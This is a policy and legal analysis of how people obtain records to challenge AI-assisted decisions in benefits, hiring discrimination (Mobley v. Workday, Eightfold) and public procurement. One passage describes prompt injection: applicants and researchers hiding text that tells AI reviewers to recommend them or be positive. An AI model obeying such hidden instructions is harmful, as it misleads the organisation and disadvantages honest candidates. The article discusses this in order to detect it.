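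According to a description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, the tool will bring more "consistency in the application of legal statutes across all cases". Consistency helps claimants if the tool applies the law correctly. If it relies on an outdated rule, it may make the same mistake in every case the rule covers. Human referees would probably disagree with one another, and their conflicting rulings might alert someone to the problem.

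An error at this stage is also hard to undo because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* notes. It is a safeguard if the referee who signs the ruling also held the hearing, since she has heard the claimant in person. But a claimant may not know to ask about the tool, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent.

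The most useful document for claimants would be a list of the tool's known faults, which Nevada may already be producing. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI* reports that when a reviewer disagrees with a draft, staff revise it and the agency investigates what happened. Records of those investigations, with personal details removed, would serve as that list. Claimants would also benefit from the test results for each type of dispute and a dated list of the laws and rulings the tool uses.

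### Why the case record is still needed

An organisation might offer to publish all its system documents instead of keeping the prompts and outputs from each case. This would be cheaper and would avoid storing extra copies of people's medical records. For some faults, the documents would also be nearly enough for people to contest a decision. Once Australians knew that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, each of them only had to show that their own debt rested on averaging.

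Most errors by generative tools affect some cases and not others. A high omission rate makes an error in the claimant's summary likely, but only the summary can show that it happened. The Houston district offered its teachers general information about the method, which the court found inadequate for the same reason.

A mistake can also occur outside the system that the documents describe. In a petition published by the National Health Law Program (2026), Nicholas Bessey challenges a cut in his yearly disability services budget from about $194,000 to $126,000. The state had used an InterRAI assessment, and he alleges, among other things, that officials relied on an edited version of his results. If that is true, the original results would reveal it, but no manual or test report would.

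System documents can justify reopening everyone's case, which a single case record can't do. Michigan's review helped people who had never appealed, though the agency still had to go back to the individual cases to separate the false findings from the true ones. Arkansas officials hesitated to help people who hadn't appealed against cuts caused by the cerebral palsy error. According to emails that Lecher saw, they discussed whether those people had given up their rights. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself hadn't found.

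### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The usual objection to publishing system documents is that people will use them to game the system. This objection is serious when the system is used to detect fraud. If a benefits agency flags any address with more than three claims, a fraudster who knows the rule will file no more than three claims from each address.

During the pandemic, Arkansas withheld the factors it used to detect unemployment fraud, arguing that "bad actors" would exploit them. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2022) had learned that an algorithm was wrongly flagging thousands of unemployment claims, delaying some payments by more than a year. It asked the state for every record containing "algo" or "algorithm". The state produced 47,977 pages with the fraud factors blacked out. It relied on one legal exemption for police investigations and another for information that would help business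 competitors, arguing that fraudsters were competing with honest claimants for benefits.

In *Arkansas Department of Commerce v. Legal Aid of Arkansas*, Justice Hudson (2022) wrote for the majority of the state's Supreme Court. The court rejected both exemptions because the agency wasn't a law enforcement body and benefit claimants weren't competitors or bidders. It didn't decide whether disclosure would lead to more fraud, because creating a new exemption was a job for the legislature. The ruling sets a precedent on Arkansas's public records law but doesn't settle the fraud objection.

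The objection is much weaker for tools that assess need or merit. If a claimant learns that supervision while cooking counts towards the benefit, and sends evidence that she needs it, she is doing what the rules require. She could lie, but she could also do that after reading the benefit's published rules. In procurement, buyers generally publish their criteria so that bidders will address them in their bids.

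Generative tools create one new way to cheat. A job applicant can hide text in a CV that tells the AI to recommend her. Keeping the tool's instructions secret offers limited protection, because a crude hidden message may work even if the applicant has never seen those instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 draft research papers with hidden messages telling AI reviewers to be positive, and the researchers presumably had not seen the reviewing tools' instructions. A record of the text that reached the model would help an organisation catch such messages, and would also help honest applicants.

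Disclosure can also be limited to what a challenge needs. In Idaho, assessors used a copyrighted test booklet and copied its scores by hand onto worksheets. An error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the booklet but barred them from using it at appeal hearings. The booklet's publisher feared lost sales and "teaching to the test". Judge Winmill replied that a protective order could restrict who saw the material, and that people would usually need only the scoring pages and worksheets.

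A fraud-screening agency could tell each person which fact triggered the flag. Someone living in a hostel could then explain why so many claims came from her address. An organised gang might submit many false claims to work out the other triggers, so the agency might show exact thresholds only to a court or an independent reviewer.

The trial court in the Arkansas records case set stricter limits. It ordered the state to hand over the full documents, but only Legal Aid's lawyers and their immediate support staff could see them, and they couldn't make electronic copies or publish anything. Lawyers can look for a faulty rule under those conditions, but they would find it hard to warn the other people it affects, and claimants without a lawyer can't see the documents.

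## Records of how others were treated

A job applicant could obtain the complete log of how an AI tool ranked her CV, find nothing wrong in it, and still have lost the job because of her age. To show that her age was the reason, she needs a comparative record, meaning data on how the same process treated other people.

Discrimination law calls for two kinds of comparison. To prove intentional discrimination, a claimant usually points to a similar person outside her group whom the employer treated better. American law also recognises disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. To prove this, she needs figures for whole groups. The employer has to justify the practice even if it meant no harm.

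### What selection rates prove

Suppose an employer uses an AI ranking to decide whom to interview, and selects 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group A (20%) and 60 of the 500 in group B (12%). The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain this one, because if both groups had the same prospects, a gap at least this wide would arise about once in 9,000 times. If each group had only 25 applicants, selecting five from A and three from B would give the same ratio, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people.

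No single applicant's log could show this, because each of the 440 rejected applicants in group B might find in their log an accurate CV, a plausible score and a rank slightly too low for an interview.

The ratio doesn't show why the gap arose. The employer might answer with a breakdown by job:

| Job | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 192 of 800 (24%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
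| Accountant | 8 of 200 (4%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

The two groups had equal success rates for each job, but Group B had a lower rate overall because most of its members applied for the job that was harder to get. An applicant therefore needs figures for each job and each stage of hiring, not just a total.

If the gap remains after the breakdown, it is still weak evidence about one person. At a rate of 20%, 100 members of group B would have advanced instead of 60. Assuming the groups were equally qualified, the bias denied 40 people an interview. The employer rejected 440, so the chance that any one of them was among the 40 is about 9%. American law can partly address this problem by shifting the burden of proof. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once claimants prove a pattern of intentional discrimination,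 the employer must show that it had lawful reasons for rejecting each of them.

Rejected applicants rarely have such figures, and the US government is now less likely to use them on applicants' behalf. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump directed the two main federal enforcement bodies to stop using disparate impact. Private claimants can still sue over disparate impact. In the EU, the leading case is *Meister* (2012), in which a company had twice rejected an engineer for the same kind of post. The Court of Justice held that the company didn't have to tell her whether it had hired someone else, but that refusing her all information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

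### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to take and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

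Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, namely rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts showing intent.

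Mobley didn't know who had been hired for any of the jobs. Lin accepted his run of rejections in place of comparative data, but only for deciding whether the case could continue. She compared it to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics. In an earlier case against Uber, a court had refused to infer a disparity from one man's termination, which it called "a single data point".

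The plaintiffs cite figures, reported in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that same chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But the same CV goes into every application, so whatever puts off one employer may put off the next. Among millions of applicants, many will also be rejected 100 times in a row without any bias. Mobley's record was a good reason to look at the data on how other applicants were treated, but it can't replace that data.

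In May 2025, Lin provisionally let other people aged 40 and over join the age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 without recommending them. Lin reasoned that the same evidence could be used to decide for the whole group whether the system disadvantages older applicants. Members could seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they would have got a job, because having to compete on unequal terms was injury enough, though claims for money might require more.

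In June 2026 Lin widened the case further by allowing claims under California law. Lin held that Workday could be directly liable for what it did from its headquarters there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

### The data the applicants could and couldn't get

The applicants first needed to know which employers had turned on Workday's AI features. Workday objected to publishing its customer list. Lin proposed in the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that people name the employers they had applied to and that an outside administrator check those names against a confidential list. The plaintiffs would later have to use the employers' records to prove that the AI hadn't recommended them. They received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employer by January 2026. Lin rebuked their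 lawyers for the delay in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the most important data in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe her decisions in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*:

| What the plaintiffs sought | Result |
|---|---|
| Workday's own tests of its tools for bias | Refused, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice |
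| Employers' data on their applicants | Refused, because Workday had no right to obtain the data from its customers on demand |
| Demographic reports on Workday's own workforce | Granted, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring |

Some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the applicant data. An employer and Workday could therefore each send the plaintiffs to the other, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together.

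The ruling on bias tests is a bigger problem for applicants. Beeler accepted that the tests had some value as evidence, as Favro notes in *AI Governance*. Yet Workday could say publicly that it tests for bias without having to disclose the results. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that expects to hand its tests to opponents may avoid testing. But Maatman and colleagues now advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction, so applicants may often be unable to see the best existing comparison.

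The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of that group's members, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

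Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is limited evidence about the features' effect, because people join a case like this after employers have turned them down, so their accounts will contain mostly rejections whether or not the features were on. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers. For example, if older applicants advanced at 0.9 times the younger rate where the features were off and 0.6 times where they were on, the features would be a plausible cause of the wider gap.

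### Testing language models with altered CVs

Researchers can create comparative data by giving a model CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models match more than 500 CVs to more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in 11.1%.

Later audits have found different patterns. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. An and colleagues equate these gaps to differences of about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations, and they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the candidate listed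 first in the prompt even more often, 63.5% of the time, and no applicant could detect that effect from her own CV.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect how different groups of applicants are treated. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants.

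These studies used older models, and they disagree even about which groups the bias favours. An applicant can't assume that an employer's tool, with its own model and instructions, behaves the same way as those studied. Such studies are most useful early in a case. Lin cited the research Mobley relied on as support for the claim that Workday's tools had caused the disparity, but Mobley still has to prove that claim.

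An expert with the employer's model and the original prompt could get much better evidence by running the applicant's own CV many times and changing only her name. For an age claim, the expert would change the graduation year and remove the earliest jobs. A consistent difference in the results would show that the trait affected the tool's output in her case. It would not show whether the recruiter followed the tool, although most people did in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues.

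### New York City's published audits

The bias audits that employers publish under New York City's Local Law 144 compare selection rates between groups. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics* explains that an independent auditor calculates the rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the highest group's rate. The employer in the worked example might therefore have to publish its ratio of 0.6, but it could keep using the tool because the law sets no minimum ratio.

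The audits leave out age and disability, so they wouldn't have helped Mobley with two of his three claims. Where a tool gives scores, the city's rules compare what share of each group scores above the median. That can hide the differences that matter most to applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 20 of 500 applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median while one of them gets nearly all the interviews. A supplier may also pool data from several employers, so the overall ratio can be good even if one employer's is bad.

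No one routinely verifies what employers publish, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a 2025 audit, DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants are therefore least likely to get figures from the employers with the most to hide.

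A published ratio well below 0.8 still identifies the tool, gives a lawyer evidence of a disparity and ought to be enough to start an investigation. A ratio of 0.95 is much weaker evidence in the employer's favour, because it might be based on other employers' applicants or an earlier version of the tool.

### Equal treatment of bidders

A losing bidder usually needs to compare its bid only with the winner's. Public buyers must treat bidders equally, and a common complaint is that the evaluators marked a weakness against one bid and ignored the same weakness in another. Suppose the winning and losing bids both fail to name a project manager, but the evaluators criticise only the losing bid. The criticism is accurate, so the loser can't find the error by reading only its own evaluation.

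Generative AI could make this inconsistency more common if evaluators run it on each bid separately. If both bids lack a manager and a tool flags the omission 70% of the time, it will flag exactly one of the two bids 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In half of those cases, the flagged bid is the one that would otherwise have won.

To prove unequal treatment, a losing bidder has to see both the winner's bid and what the evaluators wrote about it on the same point. The bid may explain the difference in treatment, for example if the winner named its manager in an appendix. In *Office Design Group* (2020), a US appeals court required a bidder to show that the bids were "substantively indistinguishable" on the point in dispute, or that the agency had applied an objective requirement inconsistently. The loser also has to show that the difference in treatment mattered. Removing the weakness from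 its own evaluation, or adding one to the winner's, might be enough.

Buyers disclose different amounts:

- In the United States, a debriefing normally covers the winner's price and overall rating and the reasons for the award, but federal rules have long barred a point-by-point comparison of the bids.
- EU law entitles a losing bidder to the "characteristics and relative advantages" of the winning bid, which may amount to a few sentences.
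- Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires an assessment summary that also covers the winning bid, with scores and explanations for each criterion.

The British summary comes closest to what a bidder needs. It would show that the winner received full marks for staffing, but perhaps not that the winner's manager was missing.

Buyers have to protect trade secrets, and a winner may fairly object to showing its methods to a competitor. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Klaipėdos* (2021) that a buyer can't simply accept a bidder's claim that information is confidential, and should consider giving a neutral summary of what it withholds. In American bid protests, the loser's outside lawyers can often read the winner's bid under a protective order, but they can't show it to their client. That works well when the issue is a missing manager, but less well when two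 network designs share a flaw that the client's engineers would spot sooner than its lawyers.

### Reversal rates and error samples in benefits

Benefit claimants can use the share of appeals that succeed as evidence that a process goes wrong, but only with care. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a US lawsuit about private health insurance, families allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short patients' nursing care. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Together, these figures show mistakes in fewer than two of every 1,000 refusals, but not whether the rest were correct. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge allowed the families' contract claims to proceed.

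A random sample avoids this problem because it includes people who gave up. A benefits department could randomly select 200 refusals in which a caseworker had used the AI summary and have specialists reread the files. If 30 refusals were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. The department should also check refusals made without the tool. If only 16 of 200 were wrong, there would be good reason to suspect the tool, unless caseworkers had been using it for the hardest files.

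The disability claimant could use these figures to argue that the reviewer shouldn't presume the summary was complete, though they wouldn't be enough on their own to win her case. Welfare groups could use them to demand that the department recheck every refusal.

She also couldn't win just by finding a neighbour with the same needs who received the benefit. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment isn't a separate ground for challenging a public body's decision, so she would have to show that the difference in treatment was irrational or broke some other rule. A tribunal deciding her claim afresh would look at her own needs. The neighbour's case would be more useful for finding a possible mistake in hers. If the neighbour's AI summary mentioned supervision and hers didn't, she could check whether it should have.

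### Protecting the people compared

Comparative records are about other people, who may not want a stranger to learn that they have depression or failed to get a job. Organisations can often address this concern by removing names. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs conceded that they didn't need applicants' names. An expert can work with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name but the job, score, outcome and group remain.

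People can still be identified from coded records. Someone who knows that a 58-year-old colleague applied for a particular job in March might recognise his record. Aggregate data are safer, and the breakdown by job in the worked example needs only four numbers for each job. But totals don't let an expert check whether the applicants were equally qualified, and they can also expose someone in a small group. If an employer reports that it had one disabled applicant and didn't advance them, anyone who knows who that applicant was learns the result.

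The usual precaution is to withhold any count below a threshold such as ten. This protects individuals but can leave out the groups that already have the most trouble proving a pattern. Combining several years of data sometimes makes the counts large enough to release. Otherwise, an independent expert could examine the individual records in confidence and report only the comparison. A similar arrangement could have satisfied the expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, who wanted a list of other people's scores.

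An organisation can also protect privacy by not recording age or race, but then nobody can compare the groups directly. Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. Such substitutes put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a real gap look smaller. If two groups of equal size had true selection rates of 20% and 12%, and a fifth of each group were misclassified, the rates would appear to be 18.4% and 13.6%. The ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.74. If the true gap were slightly smaller, the ratio could rise above the four-fifths threshold.

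## Getting and using the records

A record can help someone contest a decision only if it arrives before the deadline for a challenge. That deadline usually runs from the day of the decision, not from the day the organisation hands over its records, and some ways of getting records take longer than the deadline allows.

### Procurement

A company that loses a bid for a US federal contract usually has three days after learning the result to request a debriefing. It then has ten days from the debriefing to protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but generally only five if it wants the protest to halt the contract automatically.

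The Department of Defense gives bidders more information. CustomsMobile's *Postaward debriefing of offerors*, a copy of the department's rule from February 2026, entitles them to a debriefing on awards of $15 million or more. A bidder can then send written questions within two business days, and the debriefing stays open until the agency answers. If the bidder sends none, the five days run from the debriefing (JD Supra, *DoD's Final Rule on Enhanced Post Award*). Asking in writing whether anyone used an AI tool on the bids therefore also gives the company more time to prepare a protest. On contracts above $150 million, including those Salient and Trax lost, the loser also gets a redacted copy of the document explaining the choice of winner.

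None of this normally includes the evaluators' own notes, let alone their prompts. Those can be disclosed only after a protest begins, when the agency has 30 days to send GAO a report with the relevant documents. The company's outside lawyers can usually read the report under a protective order and have ten days to add any new grounds they find. GAO decides within 100 days. The lawyers should ask specifically for prompts and AI outputs, because an agency may not think of them as evaluation documents. National Law Review expects disputes over whether agencies have to keep and produce them, but cites no decided case.

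The US government is rewriting these rules. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies already apply the new text through temporary departures from the old one while the formal process continues, so a bidder has to check which version its buyer is using. A June 2026 proposal would make protesting to the agency itself more attractive. If an independent reviewer handles the protest, the company would receive the redacted decision document, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* also lists the final technical evaluation, so the company might receive that too. The agency would aim to answer within 35 days, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026). Comments closed in July, and no final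 rule appears to be public yet.

The final evaluation would show a false weakness like the one in Trax's case, but not a strength that an AI summary left out. A company that protests to the agency also needs to watch GAO's deadlines, because under the long-standing rules an agency protest doesn't extend the time for halting the contract through GAO.

European buyers have to wait before they sign a contract, a pause known as the standstill.

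| | What the loser receives | Minimum standstill | Time to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, larger contracts | A summary of the reasons, with the award decision | 10 days if sent electronically | Set by each country, at least 10 days |
| UK, Procurement Act 2023 | An assessment summary of its own bid and the winner's | 8 working days | 30 days from when the company knew, or should have known, of the problem |

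The British company has 30 days to sue, but to block the signing automatically it must start its claim and tell the buyer during the standstill. A public body has 20 working days to answer a freedom of information request, so a company that requests the evaluators' prompts could easily receive them after the contract is signed. In the EU, a buyer may take 15 days to answer a losing bidder's request for more detail, which is also longer than the minimum standstill. In both systems, bidders usually have only the summary when they decide whether to challenge.

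### Benefits

The disability claimant has more time. For Personal Independence Payment, she has a month to ask for mandatory reconsideration and, if that fails, another month to appeal. The department must then send her and the tribunal copies of all the relevant documents it holds, normally within 28 days. A summary that the caseworker relied on is surely relevant. But the department first decides which documents to send, and its staff may regard the summary as just a working aid, so she should ask for it explicitly and, if necessary, ask the tribunal to order its release.

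American claimants have similar rights. Before the hearing, people appealing a Medicaid decision can examine their case file and the documents the state will use. A state could argue that the AI summary is neither in the file nor something it plans to use, but the claimant could answer that the official already used it. Deadlines for unemployment appeals vary by state and are often between ten days and a month.

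In Britain, people can't get their own personal data through freedom of information law. The claimant has to make a subject access request under data protection law for the summary, and a freedom of information request for the tool's standing instructions and test results. The second kind of request can fail, as the Home Office's refusal to publish its asylum prompt shows.

A court can review whether the department acted lawfully, but usually only if the claimant has no adequate appeal. In England she must apply promptly, and no later than three months. Under its duty of candour, the department must then explain fully and honestly how it reached the decision. Judges order the release of specific documents only when the documents are needed to decide the case fairly. Court review is better suited to challenging a faulty standing instruction than a single dropped sentence, which a tribunal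 can correct by reading the file.

The claimant does not need to make any of these requests before asking for reconsideration. She can ask within the month, using the refusal letter and her own medical file, and send the summary later if it arrives.

### Employment

A rejected applicant in the EU or Britain can make a subject access request without suing or giving a reason. The employer has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. British discrimination claims have traditionally had a three-month time limit, so an employer that uses the full extension could answer at about the time the limit runs out. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the limit to six months once the change is in force.

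The request covers the applicant's own data, which should include her score and what the tool wrote about her. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on a candidate's script as the candidate's data. It was stricter in *YS* (2014), holding that an official's legal analysis of a residence application wasn't the applicant's data, although the facts about him in it were. A recruiter's remark that she "lacks leadership experience" seems comparable to the examiner's comments in *Nowak*. An instruction that the tool applied to every applicant probably isn't data about her, and the rankings of other applicants are data about those applicants.

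In the United States, most applicants have no such right against a private employer. They first have to file a discrimination complaint with a federal agency within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, and then sue. They can usually demand the employer's documents only if the lawsuit survives an early challenge. Mobley got past that challenge by pointing to more than 100 rejections, which someone turned down for one job can't do.

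### Platform workers after 2 December

Platform workers have the strongest formal rights. The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles them to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, which they can contest (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). If a company suspends a driver's account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. It has two weeks to answer a request for review. Courts must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine the system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert.

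About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but few of them can use these rights yet. Only four of the 27 member states put the directive into national law by the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which Haász lists among the countries concerned (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026).

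A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a suspended driver in France can't rely on it directly against Uber. She can ask a French court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she still has her rights under the GDPR. The most important protection she lacks is the right to a reply within two weeks.

### Eightfold and the right to dispute a file

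A lawsuit in California may give American job applicants something close to a subject access request. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first send the person a copy. People can also ask the reporting company for their file and dispute its contents, and the company normally has 30 days to investigate. An applicant could correct a mistake before the rejection became final, which almost no other route allows.

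On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job candidates for employers including Microsoft and Chevron. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports their claim that Eightfold scrapes data from sources like social media and gives applicants no chance to correct it. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms like "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their application. The case has since moved from state to federal court.

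Kistler and Bhaumik need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the Act's procedures, not that the ranking was biased or even wrong. Their claim is much simpler than Mobley's, which depends on comparing how Workday's tools treated different groups. A willful violation of the Act can cost $100 to $1,000, according to National Law Review.

The main dispute is whether the Act covers Eightfold. The Act applies to reports by a "consumer reporting agency", a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold says it only makes software that employers use internally on information people provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support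 of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes Eightfold denying that it scrapes social media.

If Eightfold adds outside data to people's applications, it looks much like an ordinary background-check company. If it only processes CVs that applicants sent to the employer, its argument is stronger, though the Act may still cover it because the Act refers to evaluating information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took a broad view of the Act in its 2024 guidance on hiring scores, but withdrew that guidance in 2025. No ruling on Eightfold's motion to dismiss appears to be public yet.

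A win would help with some errors more than others. The applicant whose experience the tool recorded as four years instead of six could see the mistake in her file and dispute it. If the company ignored her, she could sue, as a woman in Illinois is suing three credit reporting agencies over a disputed debt. A court let that case proceed, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

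An applicant whose data are accurate but whose score is badly designed has no factual error to correct. She might not even see the score, because the Act lets a company leave risk scores and similar predictors out of the file it discloses on request. She has a better chance of seeing it in the copy the employer must send before rejecting her, because that duty covers the report itself.

### How two sets of ChatGPT logs came out

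The ChatGPT records about the humanities grants and the Bellingham software contract became public within about two months of each other, in very different ways.

| | Humanities grants | Bellingham contract |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Discovery: documents and testimony that one side in a lawsuit can demand from the other | Public records request |
| Who could use it | The grantees who sued | Anyone |
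| What it reached | Spreadsheets, emails, text messages and sworn testimony | Staff chat logs, including emails pasted into them |
| When the public saw the logs | March 2026, ten months after the lawsuits began | January 2026, over six months after the mayor approved the contract |

The court let the grantees request evidence in September 2025, but the government at first produced only 23 documents from NEH to explain why it had ended some 1,400 grants, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The missing material included a shared spreadsheet that officials from several agencies had used for the review. In December, McMahon ordered in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025) that the government search the files of every agency and person involved, including their messaging apps, and make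 four officials available for questioning. The government produced about 3,700 documents in January.

It is unclear whether the grantees needed that order to get the ChatGPT spreadsheet. ACLS lists it under a number beginning "AR", which suggests it was in the administrative record, but McMahon's judgment cites it under a different number. The grantees certainly needed discovery to find out what people had done besides using ChatGPT, because the spreadsheet could show what the model had received but not what Cavanaugh and Fox had read. Cavanaugh answered "We did not" when asked whether he and Fox had looked at the grant applications.

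The Bellingham records came out partly by luck, because the reporters weren't investigating the contract. According to OPB, they asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle was still sending its records in instalments.

Origin, the company the employee had tried to exclude, could have made the same request, but it had no obvious reason to. Bidding was also open for only 13 days, the legal minimum, so even a request on the first day would probably not have produced the logs before bids were due. A company can more realistically use a records request to find out afterwards why its bid lost, but it needs to check whether it can still challenge the award.

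### Does a prompt belong in the administrative record?

American courts usually judge an agency's decision on the administrative record, the file of materials the agency had before it. In a December 2025 ruling quoted by Law & Crime, Judge McMahon held that review could not proceed where "the materials considered by those who made the decision" were missing. She counted among them material from DOGE and other agencies that had shaped the terminations. By that standard, an AI summary that a caseworker read belongs in the record, because the caseworker considered it.

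Including the prompt is less straightforward, since the caseworker wrote it. The best argument for including it is that otherwise nobody can tell whether an omission was caused by the tool or by the caseworker's instructions.

The government will probably reply that prompts are internal deliberation. American law protects advice and discussion that come before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that deliberative documents normally aren't part of the administrative record.

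The government claimed this protection in the grants case and lost. McMahon held in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) that it doesn't apply where a lawsuit depends on the government's intent, and that some of the documents concerned only routine steps after the decision. Her ruling doesn't discuss prompts, and its holding on intent may not help the disability claimant, who accuses the caseworker of missing a fact, not of having a hidden motive.

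The claimant would also face an unfavourable precedent from 1974, *Montrose Chemical v. Train*. Officials had summarised thousands of pages of evidence from a hearing on the pesticide DDT. The appeals court held that the government could refuse a freedom of information request for the summaries, because choosing which facts to include was part of deliberating. A benefits department could make the same argument about a summary of a medical file.

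The claimant would have two good replies. First, all the evidence in *Montrose* was already public and the company wanted to see how officials had weighed it, whereas she wants to know whether a fact reached the person deciding her claim. Second, the protection exists to keep staff candid, and a language model won't write a more guarded summary because a claimant might read it later. The second reply doesn't work for the prompt, because a caseworker who types "this claim looks weak to me, am I missing anything?" is writing much as they would to a colleague, and might stop asking if claimants could read the question.

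Public bodies have nonetheless released prompts. Bellingham and Everett treated theirs as public records, and in March 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. These releases show that officials don't always regard prompts as protected, but they don't oblige other bodies to release theirs.

### Trade secrets, lawyers and security

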